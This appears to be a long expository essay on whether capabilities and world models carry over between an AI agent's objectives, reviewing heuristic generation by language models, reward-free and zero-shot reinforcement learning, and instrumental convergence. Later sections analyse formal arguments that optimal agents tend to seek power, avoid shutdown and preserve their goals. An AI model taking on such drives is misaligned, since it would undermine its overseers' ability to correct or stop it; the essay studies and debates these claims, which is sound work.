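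### Building a heuristic for a single task

The fairest test for one-off objectives counts the time spent building a heuristic against each task. Tuisov and colleagues ran this test on numeric planning problems. Their system had ten minutes per problem, including the time a language model took to write heuristics, usually 10 to 45 seconds each. With GPT-4.1, the system solved 207 of 360 problems using the first heuristic that compiled, and 247 when it could try up to ten per problem. The best single general heuristic solved 217 in the same time, so building a new heuristic can be worthwhile even for one task. However, a hand-picked combination of six general methods solved 295.

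When Tuisov and colleagues set GPT-5.1 to reason for longer, the share of its heuristics that succeeded rose from 43% to 55%, but the average writing time rose from 45 to 235 seconds. Under the ten-minute limit, the improvement didn't make up for having fewer attempts.

Tuisov and colleagues also tested whether a heuristic should be specific to one goal. Normally GPT-4.1 was given only the rules of the domain and its goal test. Adding the particular starting state and goal reduced the number of solved problems from 247 to 225. The effect varied widely across domains. The number rose from 4 to 14 out of 20 in a domain about adjusting counters, and fell from 20 to 3 in one about trading goods. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 was too weak to use the extra information.

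Most of the other generators also build heuristics for a domain rather than for a single goal. For example, R1's Blocksworld heuristic reads the required arrangement from each task, so a new arrangement doesn't need a new program, though a new kind of goal might. LeanPlan's proofs depend on assumptions that can include the form of the goal, and the planner does not use a heuristic on any task that breaks them. The experiments therefore give good evidence about how much work a new domain requires, but little about how much a very different goal requires in a familiar domain.

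### Universal search as the theoretical limit

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm are the extreme case of a generator, because they can find a good specialist without knowing anything about a problem's subject. Hutter's algorithm runs three processes at once:

- The first uses 10% of the computing time to go through all possible proofs, looking for ones that show that some program solves the problem within a certain time.
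- The second uses another 10% to calculate those time limits for the current input.
- The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

The third process stops and restarts, doubling the length of its run each time, so that it can switch to a faster program when one is found. In the worst case, these restarts make it take four times as many steps as the best program's time limit. Since it has only 80% of the computing time, the total time is 4/0.8 = 5 times that limit.

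Hutter's example is multiplying large tables of numbers. Nobody knows how fast the best method is. If someone could prove that a faster method exists and works, Hutter's algorithm would eventually match it to within this factor, without anyone having to discover it.

Most of the huge constant in Hutter's time bound is the time needed to find the proof, which plays the same role as the building time C. An agent that saved the program it found would need to do this search only once, but no realistic number of tasks could save enough time to make up for it. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", though he notes that researchers have had some success with carefully adapted versions of Levin search.

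Language models avoid most of this computation by guessing well. If a useful heuristic is a program of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, Levin search would give it one part in 2^16,000 (about 10^4,800) of its computing time. R1's Spanner program is longer than this, yet the model produced it within 25 attempts. It could do so because training on a huge amount of human writing and code had taught it which programs are likely to be useful. Practical generators therefore depend on prior knowledge and may be much less effective where it doesn't apply.

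### The no-free-lunch theorems one level up

Choosing or designing a heuristic is itself a search problem, so the no-free-lunch theorems could apply to it too. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), a survey of programs that pick a solving method for each problem, raises this objection. Averaged over all possible problems, such a program would gain nothing, because its bad choices on some problems would cancel out its good choices on others. The same objection would apply to a program that designed the selection program, and to every further level.

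The objection is correct, but it has the same limits as the original theorems. The survey reports that most of the systems it covers improved performance in practice. Language models can also read the rules of a domain before proposing a heuristic, so they are not confined to black-box search.

Poli and Graff, in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, prove that in some practical situations, some methods of searching for heuristics outperform others. This can happen when different heuristics have identical effects. For example, doubling every estimate a heuristic makes doesn't change the order in which a greedy search examines states, so a generator that tests only one of the two versions saves a trial.

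*Free lunches for function and program induction* (Poli, Graff Guerrero and McPhee, 2009) extends the result to searches for programs and functions in various practical problems. These proofs show that a heuristic generator can be better than chance, but not how much better.

### Finding informative training tasks

To choose between candidate heuristics, a generator usually needs tasks that some of them can solve and others can't. If every training task is too hard for every candidate, they all score zero, and the scores can't guide the search for a better one. Gestrin and Seipp reduced this problem by using training tasks of increasing difficulty and rewarding speed as well as the number of tasks solved, so that smaller improvements in a heuristic could change its score.

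Training tasks can also be too similar. In Cisterns, one of LeanPlan's new domains, the planner rejected three test tasks because they broke assumptions that had held in all 20 training tasks. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more varied training tasks might have led to a heuristic that covered them. But these were the only rejections in 1,170 tests, and the heuristics often worked on problems much larger than any in training. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

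An agent with an unfamiliar objective may have no training tasks. It could make its own by simplifying the objective, for example by planning a small workshop before a large factory. This works only if what the agent learns from the simpler version helps with the full one, which isn't the case for a goal such as finding a file with a given hash.

### Familiar problems and new ones

Generators also tend to reproduce memorised ideas. Gestrin and Seipp started one evolutionary run from a heuristic that gives no guidance and did not show the language models the FF method. The run still produced a version of FF, which indicates that the models had memorised it. This was the heuristic that beat all the existing general ones, so the bias helped here, but it could be a handicap on a problem where FF's approach is wrong.

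Names also affect how well language models write heuristics. Tuisov and colleagues found that the models did badly in two domains, Pathways and Settlers, and they think uninformative variable names and unclear goals caused this. GPT-4.1's heuristics solved 1 of 20 problems in Pathways, while the combination of general methods solved 13. Names don't affect a planner such as FF, because it uses only the formal structure of the actions. Phung and colleagues suggest disguising the names in well-known test domains to measure how far language models rely on having seen those domains before.

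Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Wentworth's essay, proposed judging an agent's generality by whether it can generate heuristics for new tasks instead of reusing a few old ones. LeanPlan's three new domains come close to such a test because they were not public before the experiments. LeanPlan solved 67 of their 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Most of the advantage came from Qubit Routing, where LeanPlan solved 22 tasks and Scorpion solved 7. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have done more than recall heuristics for these domains, although it could still draw on familiar techniques such as counting the actions that every plan must include.

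How hard it is for a language model to make a new heuristic depends partly on how familiar the problem is. Making paperclips is a strange goal, but it involves familiar problems. A medical goal could be harder for the same model if the variables in its domain had meaningless names.

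## What one world model can serve, and what the sharing costs

When an agent's goal changes, it needs fewer new heuristics if its old ones still work. Wentworth expects many to keep working, because he thinks heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, if someone has little free time, looking for a gap in the calendar is a good first step in planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema, but it is a poor first step for any of these if they have plenty.

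Wentworth also gives the example of a maze, where a heuristic that fits the layout of the walls works for many starting points and destinations. Suppose a wall with a single door divides a maze of 2,000 squares into two equal halves. An agent that has measured the distance from every square to the door can add two of these distances to get the exact shortest distance between any two squares in different halves. The 2,000 measurements are enough to calculate this distance for a million pairs of squares.

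He gives two reasons for this pattern. First, many goals in the same environment face the same constraints, such as the laws of physics and limited time and money, and the same few constraints are often the bottleneck. Second, distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities. For example, a factory that buys steel usually needs to know the steel's price and quality, but not the history of the mine.

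The claim has limits. The distances to the door don't help in planning a route within one half of the maze, and they help little with a goal such as repainting the walls. Leon Lang, summarising the essay in a comment, restricted the claim to similar types of goal, such as reaching one city or another. In Rob's coffee heuristic, the distances between the four places would help with any delivery, but the three steps it adds apply only to coffee.

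### The price of not knowing the objective

An agent may need to know much more about the world to be ready for every objective than to pursue one, even if that knowledge is useful for all of them. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much more. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In their version, the agent first explores without rewards, then receives a reward function, which can assign any reward from 0 to 1 to each action in each state. It must then find a nearly optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) without exploring further.

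The table shows how many episodes of exploration the agent needs, ignoring constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε how far the policy's total reward may fall short of the best possible.

| Situation | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent knows its reward function from the start | S × A × H² / ε² |
| Any reward function is possible: minimum for every method | S² × A × H² / ε² |
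| Any reward function is possible: enough for Jin and colleagues' method when ε is small | S² × A × H⁵ / ε² |

The amount of data an agent needs grows in proportion to the number of states when it knows its reward function, and with the square of that number when it doesn't. In a world with a thousand states, preparing for every reward function takes at least about a thousand times as much exploration as preparing for one known reward function.

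To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose an action leads at random to one of 1,000 end states, all about equally likely. If the agent knows which 500 earn a reward, it only has to estimate the chance of landing in one of them. Getting within 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 tries. If any set of end states might earn the reward, the agent has to learn the whole distribution, which takes on the order of 100,000 tries. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a world with many such choices. One factor of S comes from the number of states where the agent must choose, and the other from the number of states each choice can lead to.

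The extra factor therefore comes from chance. If an action always has the same outcome in a given state, one try is enough to learn that outcome for all reward functions. Rob has 64 states and six actions, so he has at most 384 outcomes to learn. If he only ever delivered coffee, he could ignore the mail, which would leave 16 states, four actions and 64 outcomes. Learning the full model would still take six times as many tries.

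If an agent explored afresh for each new reward function, its total exploration would reach the minimum needed for general exploration after about S reward functions. An agent with one permanent objective would never make up for the extra work of exploring generally, unless its subgoals were varied enough to need the same knowledge. The minimum assumes that the agent must be ready for every possible reward function, and Jin and colleagues left open whether it also applies to a short list fixed in advance.

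General exploration can take far fewer episodes when the world has structure. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports that when d features per state are enough to describe the world in a suitable linear form, the number of episodes a known method needs grows with d³ and does not depend on the number of states, S. With ten features and a million states, d³ is 1,000 and S² is a trillion.

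### Learning visits before rewards

An agent with a good world model must still plan for each new reward function. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent tries to do this planning in advance so that it can respond immediately. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that this is easy with unlimited resources, because the agent can learn the best policy for every possible reward function beforehand. But with ten reward levels and Rob's 64 states, there would be 10^64 reward functions.

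More practical methods use the fact that an agent can predict where a policy will take it without knowing the rewards. For each policy, the agent learns how many times it will visit each state, counting later visits for less. Once it has a reward function r, it can calculate the policy's value as

value = Σ over states s of visits(s) × r(s).

For example, suppose a robot starts in the leftmost of three rooms in a row. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring room, and each visit counts half as much as the one before. The table shows the visits for three plans.

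| Plan | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left room | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the middle room and stay there | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Go to the right room and stay there | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last plan, the robot is in the middle room after one step, which counts as 1, and in the right room from then on, which counts as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If each visit earns 3 in the left room, 0 in the middle room and 4 in the right room, staying is worth 2 × 3 = 6 and going right is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, so the robot should stay. Whatever the rewards, one of these three plans is at least as good as any other plan.

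### Compressing the table

A large world has too many states for such a table. Successor features replace it with a short description of each state, consisting of d numbers called features. The agent predicts the future totals of these features instead of its visits to each state. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that the two are equivalent if every state has its own feature. The method has three steps:

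1. Before the agent has a reward function, it learns a policy for each set of weights z. This policy is the best one for the reward obtained by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.
2. When a reward function arrives, the agent finds the weights that match it most closely, usually by least squares.
3. The agent follows the policy it has already learned for those weights.

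Suppose the robot has a single feature, which is −1 in the left room, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If all rooms count equally, the best-fitting weight is

z = (reward on the right − reward on the left) / 2.

The robot goes right if z is positive and stays on the left if z is negative.

| Rewards (left, middle, right) | Best plan | Value | Plan with one feature | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
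| 0, 0, 4 | Go right | 4 | Go right | 4 |
| 4, 0, 0 | Stay left | 8 | Stay left | 8 |
| 3, 0, 4 | Stay left | 6 | Go right | 4 |
| 0, 5, 1 | Go to the middle | 10 | Go right | 6 |

A second feature with the values 1, −2 and 1 would correct both errors. Together, the two features can match any reward function except for a constant added to every room, which does not affect the choice of plan.

With successor features, the designer or a separate learning method must choose the features, while forward-backward representations learn them along with the policies. A "backward" network gives each state a code of d numbers, and a "forward" network gives a code of the same length to each combination of current state, action and policy. Training adjusts the networks so that the dot product of a forward code and a state's backward code approximates how much the agent will visit that state later. For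 a new reward function, the agent averages the states' backward codes, weighted by their rewards, to get z. It then chooses the action whose forward code has the highest dot product with z.

Touati and colleagues explain that both methods guarantee an optimal policy only for a d-dimensional family of reward functions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. That is 384 for Rob and infinite for a world with continuous states. With a smaller representation, the predicted value can be wrong by any amount for some reward functions. For example, if the middle room earns the one-feature robot k and the other rooms earn nothing, z is 0, so the robot predicts no reward from any plan. The best plan is worth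 2k, so the error grows without limit as k increases.

### Reward functions that share a policy

The reward functions 3, 0, 4 and 0, 5, 1 both give the robot a weight of ½, so it treats them as the same objective. Any finite code must group some reward functions in this way. Ollivier (2025) proves in *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* that the best policy for a group is the optimal policy for the group's average reward function. This average depends on how likely each reward function is, so the method needs a prior, meaning a probability for each objective before the agent receives one.

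Ollivier shows that successor features implicitly contain such a prior. The usual way of fitting their weights gives the best average performance if the reward in each state is an independent random number (white noise). This prior is much like the patternless average in the no-free-lunch theorems, but the features can still be informative because they also reflect how the world works.

This prior can produce very narrow features. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, values the distant future almost as much as the present, and has only one feature. Ollivier proves that the best feature is nonzero at only two states. The agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the better one, just as the robot compares the left and right rooms and ignores the middle. Assuming that nearby states have similar rewards only changes which two states the agent compares. Ollivier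 suggests mixing several priors, but says it is unclear how much this would help.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), also by Ollivier, is more encouraging about sharing features across objectives. It finds that the same features are best for three families of reward functions: a reward at one random state, random rewards at every state, and random rewards scattered over some of the states. These features depend on how the world works and how far ahead the agent looks. In a deterministic world, a far-sighted agent needs features that capture large-scale differences between regions, while a very short-sighted one needs features that distinguish its immediate options.

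This is a mathematical version of Wentworth's claim, but its assumptions are restrictive. The agent must stay close to a reference policy, and the rewards in all three families are placed without regard to meaning or pattern. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the features.

### Zero-shot learning in practice

Zero-shot agents often perform well despite these limits. In 2022, Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward representations on 13 tasks. With good exploration data, the agents scored 85% as high as agents trained on the same data with the rewards included.

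Forward-backward training can be unstable because the policies and the forward codes depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by learning which states one fixed policy visits, then improving on that policy by a single step for each new reward function. Their method raised zero-shot performance by an average of 24% across ten test domains, but a single step of improvement does not generally reach the best policy.

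An agent can also fail to use a good policy it has already learned. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the weights that best match a reward function don't always retrieve the best-performing policy. The robot makes this mistake with the rewards 3, 0, 4. It has learned to stay on the left for any negative weight, but the closest-matching weight is ½, so it goes right.

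Telling the agent what its objective is can also take a lot of work. Zero-shot methods usually need the rewards for a sample of states, which people may have to label. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that instead tries out policies and observes the rewards, and can identify a new reward function within a handful of episodes. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also has the agent explore when the reward is a black box. An agent that can read its objective doesn't need labels or exploration to identify it.

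According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that use these methods adapt to new objectives in a fixed environment but fail when the environment changes. This is consistent with a theoretical argument by Richens and colleagues that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, but it may need to know this if part of the world starts working differently.

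Some objectives also can't be expressed as reward functions. For example, a fixed reward for each visit can't express the goal of dividing an agent's time evenly among several rooms. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses the wider class that includes these objectives, and shows that even an exact forward-backward representation may fail to find the optimal policy when that policy chooses actions at random.

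### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a world model, though some AI researchers hope to build general agents without one. Their theorem covers the bounded agents described earlier, whose chance of achieving a goal of up to n sequential steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other.

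Under these conditions, the agent's responses to different goals are enough to work out the probability P of every transition in the world, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim for at most three openings in ten presses, or for more than three. A competent agent will tend to choose the more likely result. Repeating the test with other numbers shows where its choice changes, which gives an estimate of how often the button works.

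The table shows the largest possible error for a transition that happens half the time.

| Steps in the goal (n) | At least 90% of the best success rate | At least 10% of the best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percentage points | No useful limit |
| 100 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

Even an agent that is fairly poor at very long tasks must therefore contain an accurate model of common events, though its model of rare events can be much less accurate. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best success rate on 100-step tasks, the error in its estimated probability of a one-in-a-thousand event can be nearly five times the true probability.

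The proof requires the agent to be competent at only n well-chosen goals, so being competent at a small set of goals can require enough knowledge to plan for any goal. This strongly supports the idea that different objectives share knowledge of the world.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of random experience and extracted a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of goal the agents had learned to handle.

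The theorem does not apply to an agent with only one goal, which might know just enough to achieve it. It also does not apply to an agent that cares only about the result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can make perfect choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities. Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, which the agent might not use to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers the case where the agent can't see the whole state of the world.

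### Where a prior over objectives enters

An accurate world model contains enough information to find a good policy for any well-defined objective about the states it describes. A planner with this model can treat 3, 0, 4 and 0, 5, 1 as different objectives because it doesn't have to compress them into one number. The errors in the three-room example come from replacing planning with policies learned in advance. A planner avoids these errors by searching again for each objective, which takes computation every time.

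The planner still depends on earlier decisions about which objectives matter, including the decision about what to put in the model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that models can represent different parts of the world in different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. A warehouse robot's model might include the position of every box but not the colour of its label. The robot could plan for any objective about box positions, even absurd ones, but not for an objective about label colours.

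Another decision is how to explore. Jin and colleagues' method first learns to reach each state, then ignores states that no policy is likely to reach. In their example, the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one state. Ignoring that state is safe because no reward is greater than 1. If an objective gave it a reward of a trillion, the agent's expected reward would depend almost entirely on reaching it. An agent that learns from existing data is similarly biased towards the states that occur often in that data.

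A world model is less useful for objectives that depend on details it leaves out. The choice of what to leave out doesn't generally favour humane objectives over strange ones, since both often need the same knowledge.

An agent given such an objective can extend its model, but this takes more learning. Adding the colour of one box's label, which can be either of two colours, doubles the number of states. Under Jin and colleagues' bounds, this doubles the exploration needed for one known reward function and quadruples the minimum needed to cover every possible reward function. The increase can be much smaller if the agent knows that the colour affects nothing else, because it can then learn about the colour separately.

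## Subgoals that most objectives have in common

A paperclip factory and a vaccine factory both need electricity, machines and a way to repair them. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals often require the same intermediate aims, called convergent subgoals. Stephen Omohundro gave an early account in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* quotes his claim that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources", meaning space, time, matter and free energy.

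Bostrom's 2012 paper made the idea a general thesis. A subgoal is convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His examples are staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources.

Writers on AI risk mostly use the thesis to predict what an agent with unknown goals would do, but it also matters for efficiency. If most objectives call for knowledge, resources and continued operation, an agent that gets better at securing them also gets better at pursuing most objectives. Arbital takes this as support for strong orthogonality in practice, since a capable agent would not need to value survival or knowledge for their own sake.

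Arbital also suggests making "most objectives" precise by taking every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, treating each as a rule for scoring outcomes, and discarding the intractable ones. A strategy is convergent if, for at least 90% of the remaining rules, the best plan an agent could find would use it. Nobody has done this count, so in practice the 90% is a judgement. The strategy must also beat its alternatives. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets a traveller there, but it isn't a good strategy if another seller charges $400.

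### Shared and specific costs

Suppose the cost of pursuing an objective G has two parts:

cost(G) = S + c(G),

where S covers work that most objectives need, such as learning physics and building a power supply, and c(G) covers work that only G needs. If S is 95 and c(G) is 5 for each of ten manufacturing goals, ten agents that each start from nothing spend 1,000 in total. One agent that does the shared work once and reuses the results spends 95 + 10 × 5 = 145. Wentworth describes storing solutions to common subproblems as a general way to speed up search, because convergent subproblems keep coming up.

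The split also affects how far a general search falls behind a specialist. Suppose shared work takes up a fraction p of the specialist's time. If the general search is equally fast at this work but k times slower at the rest, it takes

p + (1 − p) × k

times as long overall. When p is 0.95 and k is 10, the general search takes only 1.45 times as long. When k is a million, it takes about 50,000 times as long, so a large shared part cannot make up for a hopeless search in the specific part.

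These numbers are illustrative, and the real size of S depends on how broadly one describes the shared work. "Acquire resources" helps with almost any objective but is too vague to practise. An agent can practise mining with pickaxes, but Arbital points out that such a narrow method is much less likely to be the best. The savings come from skills between these extremes, such as arranging transport or diagnosing a broken machine.

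### Paperclips and hashes

Most of the work in large-scale paperclip production is shared with other objectives. An agent has to find metal, generate power, build machines and keep them running, and only the last step, bending the wire, is specific to paperclips. An agent looking for a file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros also needs power and machines, but then has to do a search that, as far as anyone knows, it can't shorten much.

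The table shows what extra resources would do for each objective if the agent started with enough to make a billion paperclips or try 2^80 files, and if output grew in proportion to resources.

| Resources | Paperclips | Leading zeros in the best hash, roughly | Chance of finding 512 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 billion | 80 | 10^−130 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 trillion | 90 | 10^−127 |
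| 1,000,000 times as much | 1,000 trillion | 100 | 10^−124 |

The hash-seeker would still want more computers, because they multiply its tiny chance of success. It could become as good as the paperclip maker at gaining resources and still fail at its final goal. Whether the computers help it depends on what "help" means. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and expresses doubt that existing accounts can support the dangerous kind of convergence. Arbital's definition avoids this problem for the hash-seeker by excluding intractable goals.

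### Whether a paperclip maximiser would do good science

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that wants only paperclips would still study subjects such as electromagnetism if doing so would eventually lead to more paperclips. A critic of orthogonality who expects the agent to study only paperclips, and so to miss these discoveries, is in his view claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If people can see that studying electromagnetism would help, an equally capable agent can see it too. Similarly, Arbital points out that airline passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, without needing a separate desire to buy tickets.

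An agent can work out what an experiment is worth in paperclips. Suppose its usual alloy yields 1,000 paperclips in the next batch. A new alloy has a 20% chance of yielding 2,000 and an 80% chance of yielding 500, an average of 800, so the agent would not switch without a test. If it tests the new alloy first and then uses the better one, it can expect

0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 1,200.

The test is therefore worth up to 200 paperclips. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake might give up 300 to run it, and would then make fewer paperclips overall.

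This calculation is easy because the agent already knows the possible results and their probabilities. In basic research, it might have little idea what it would find or what the findings would be good for. Yudkowsky grants that an efficient agent must choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and seems to need some way to rank them. He says the argument depends on instrumental convergence here, but doesn't explain the step.

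General-purpose search may stay efficient across objectives partly because discoveries with many uses rank highly for many of them. A paperclip maker and a medical agent would both have reason to study physics and computing early. Later, the paperclip maker would study metallurgy and the medical agent immunology. An agent can also use curiosity as a heuristic. If open-ended research has often been useful, the agent can do some without predicting each result. Exploration bonuses serve the same purpose in game-playing agents.

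DQN's failure at Montezuma's Revenge suggests that the worry is still serious. Yudkowsky's argument assumes an agent that can judge the value of research at least as well as people can, and an agent with a poor world model may not be able to. But judging research poorly would also hinder an agent with medical goals. The argument therefore better supports the claim that an agent pursuing paperclips is at no disadvantage to one pursuing humane goals than the claim that curiosity for its own sake is never an advantage.

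### Turner and colleagues on power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of when most objectives favour the same choices. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that each is fully visible to the agent, and that the agent always follows an optimal policy. A reward function gives each state a reward. The "power" of a state is roughly the reward an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions.

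To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. A choice tends to be optimal if at least as many of these shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. The no-free-lunch theorems instead shuffle the scores of plans. Turner and colleagues' method keeps the routes between states fixed, so the structure of the world can favour some choices over others.

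Suppose an agent can shut down for good or settle permanently in one of three rooms, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways, and staying on is best in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that a choice tends to be optimal if the long-run outcomes it leaves open include a copy of those another choice leaves open, provided the two sets don't overlap. In the game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour staying alive at the start, even though most don't resemble the game's usual score.

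*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves only that at least half of the shuffles agree. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this lower bound to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example much like the one above. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately in Pac-Man.

However, seeking more power is not always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the higher-power state is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

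Power also depends on what an agent can work out. Suppose one room leads to two final states, and half of the available actions lead to each. Another room leads to three final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more power in the second room, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random has more power in the first, because it will almost certainly never find the two special actions. A subgoal that is convergent for ideal agents may therefore be useless to bounded ones. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

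### Gallow on desires drawn at random

Even if power is useful to have, an agent may not find it worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but would take most people more time than they think it is worth. He therefore asks which acts an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random.

Gallow's model assigns a random value to each complete way the world could go. The values are independent, have the same mean, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. A complete description of the world includes the agent's own choice, so two different acts never lead to exactly the same outcome.

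Under these assumptions, an agent facing a one-off choice between any two acts is equally likely to prefer either. With n acts available, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. He does find three weaker biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An uncertain act averages over many outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best option. In an illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.
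- **Preserving desires.** Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose A or B, while one that changes them will certainly choose A. There are three possible outcomes, and two of them require keeping the old desires. If their values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must take it or wait. If it cares only about which prize it gets, the first is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits nine times out of ten.

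The third bias can work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing makes more choices possible later, so random desires can favour it.

How much these results matter depends on where objectives come from. Gallow's random desires are nearly all patternless, like the scoring functions in the no-free-lunch theorems. A desire for paperclips has an obvious pattern, since more paperclips are always better and metal and energy help to make them. Gallow's results are strong evidence against inferring convergence just from not knowing what an agent wants, but much weaker evidence about objectives with short descriptions, which are the ones Arbital's definition counts.

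### Later replies

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of convergence. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcome, which they may be able to reach in several ways. He shows that power is a convergent subgoal on several definitions, but that some options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. A paperclip maker may prefer steel to computers, while a codebreaker prefers the reverse. Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers most.

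In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how Turner and colleagues count objectives. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three rooms, 97% of shuffles put the highest reward in Dreamland. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would go there.

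One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting method that made it look as if few objectives favor shutdown. He also argues that training makes some objectives far more likely than their shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers try to choose good reward functions, but thought avoiding bad incentives might still be hard.

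The claim that agents will preserve their goals is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it still has.

### Objectives that share little

Short-sighted objectives give an agent little reason to pursue convergent subgoals. If Turner and colleagues' agent cares only about its next reward, and rewards are independent draws from one distribution, it is no more likely to choose the side that leaves it more options later. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or invent technology would delay the delivery. The agent would still benefit from shared skills, such as finding its way around a city, if it had already learned them.

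Agents whose goal is to do little or nothing share even fewer of these subgoals. An agent that wants only to shut itself down at once has no reason to keep itself running. Arbital also describes agents with a limited task and a penalty for side effects, which would probably use as few resources as they could. Without the penalty, even a modest-sounding task may not limit resource use. For example, an agent that wants to keep one button pressed could always use another star's energy to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

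An objective that restricts the agent's own methods can rule out tools that are useful for most objectives. An agent that wants to make paperclips without superconductors loses one useful technology but can keep most of the others, while an agent that wants to get through a maze without planning ahead can't use a general search at all.

An objective that shares little with others may still be easy, because c(G) can also be small. For example, shutting down may take a single action, and practice at other objectives would hardly affect how well an agent does it.

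## Whether bounded agents gain efficiency by tying their skill to their goals

Agents with very different objectives can share many skills, because they pursue many of the same subgoals. But an agent with limited time, memory and data might do better by learning only what its own objective needs. According to this bundling view, the most efficient design for a bounded agent mixes skill and goal so closely that a designer could not replace the goal and keep the skill. An agent with three separate parts would still be possible on this view, but it would be wasteful.

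### Planning each action or learning a habit

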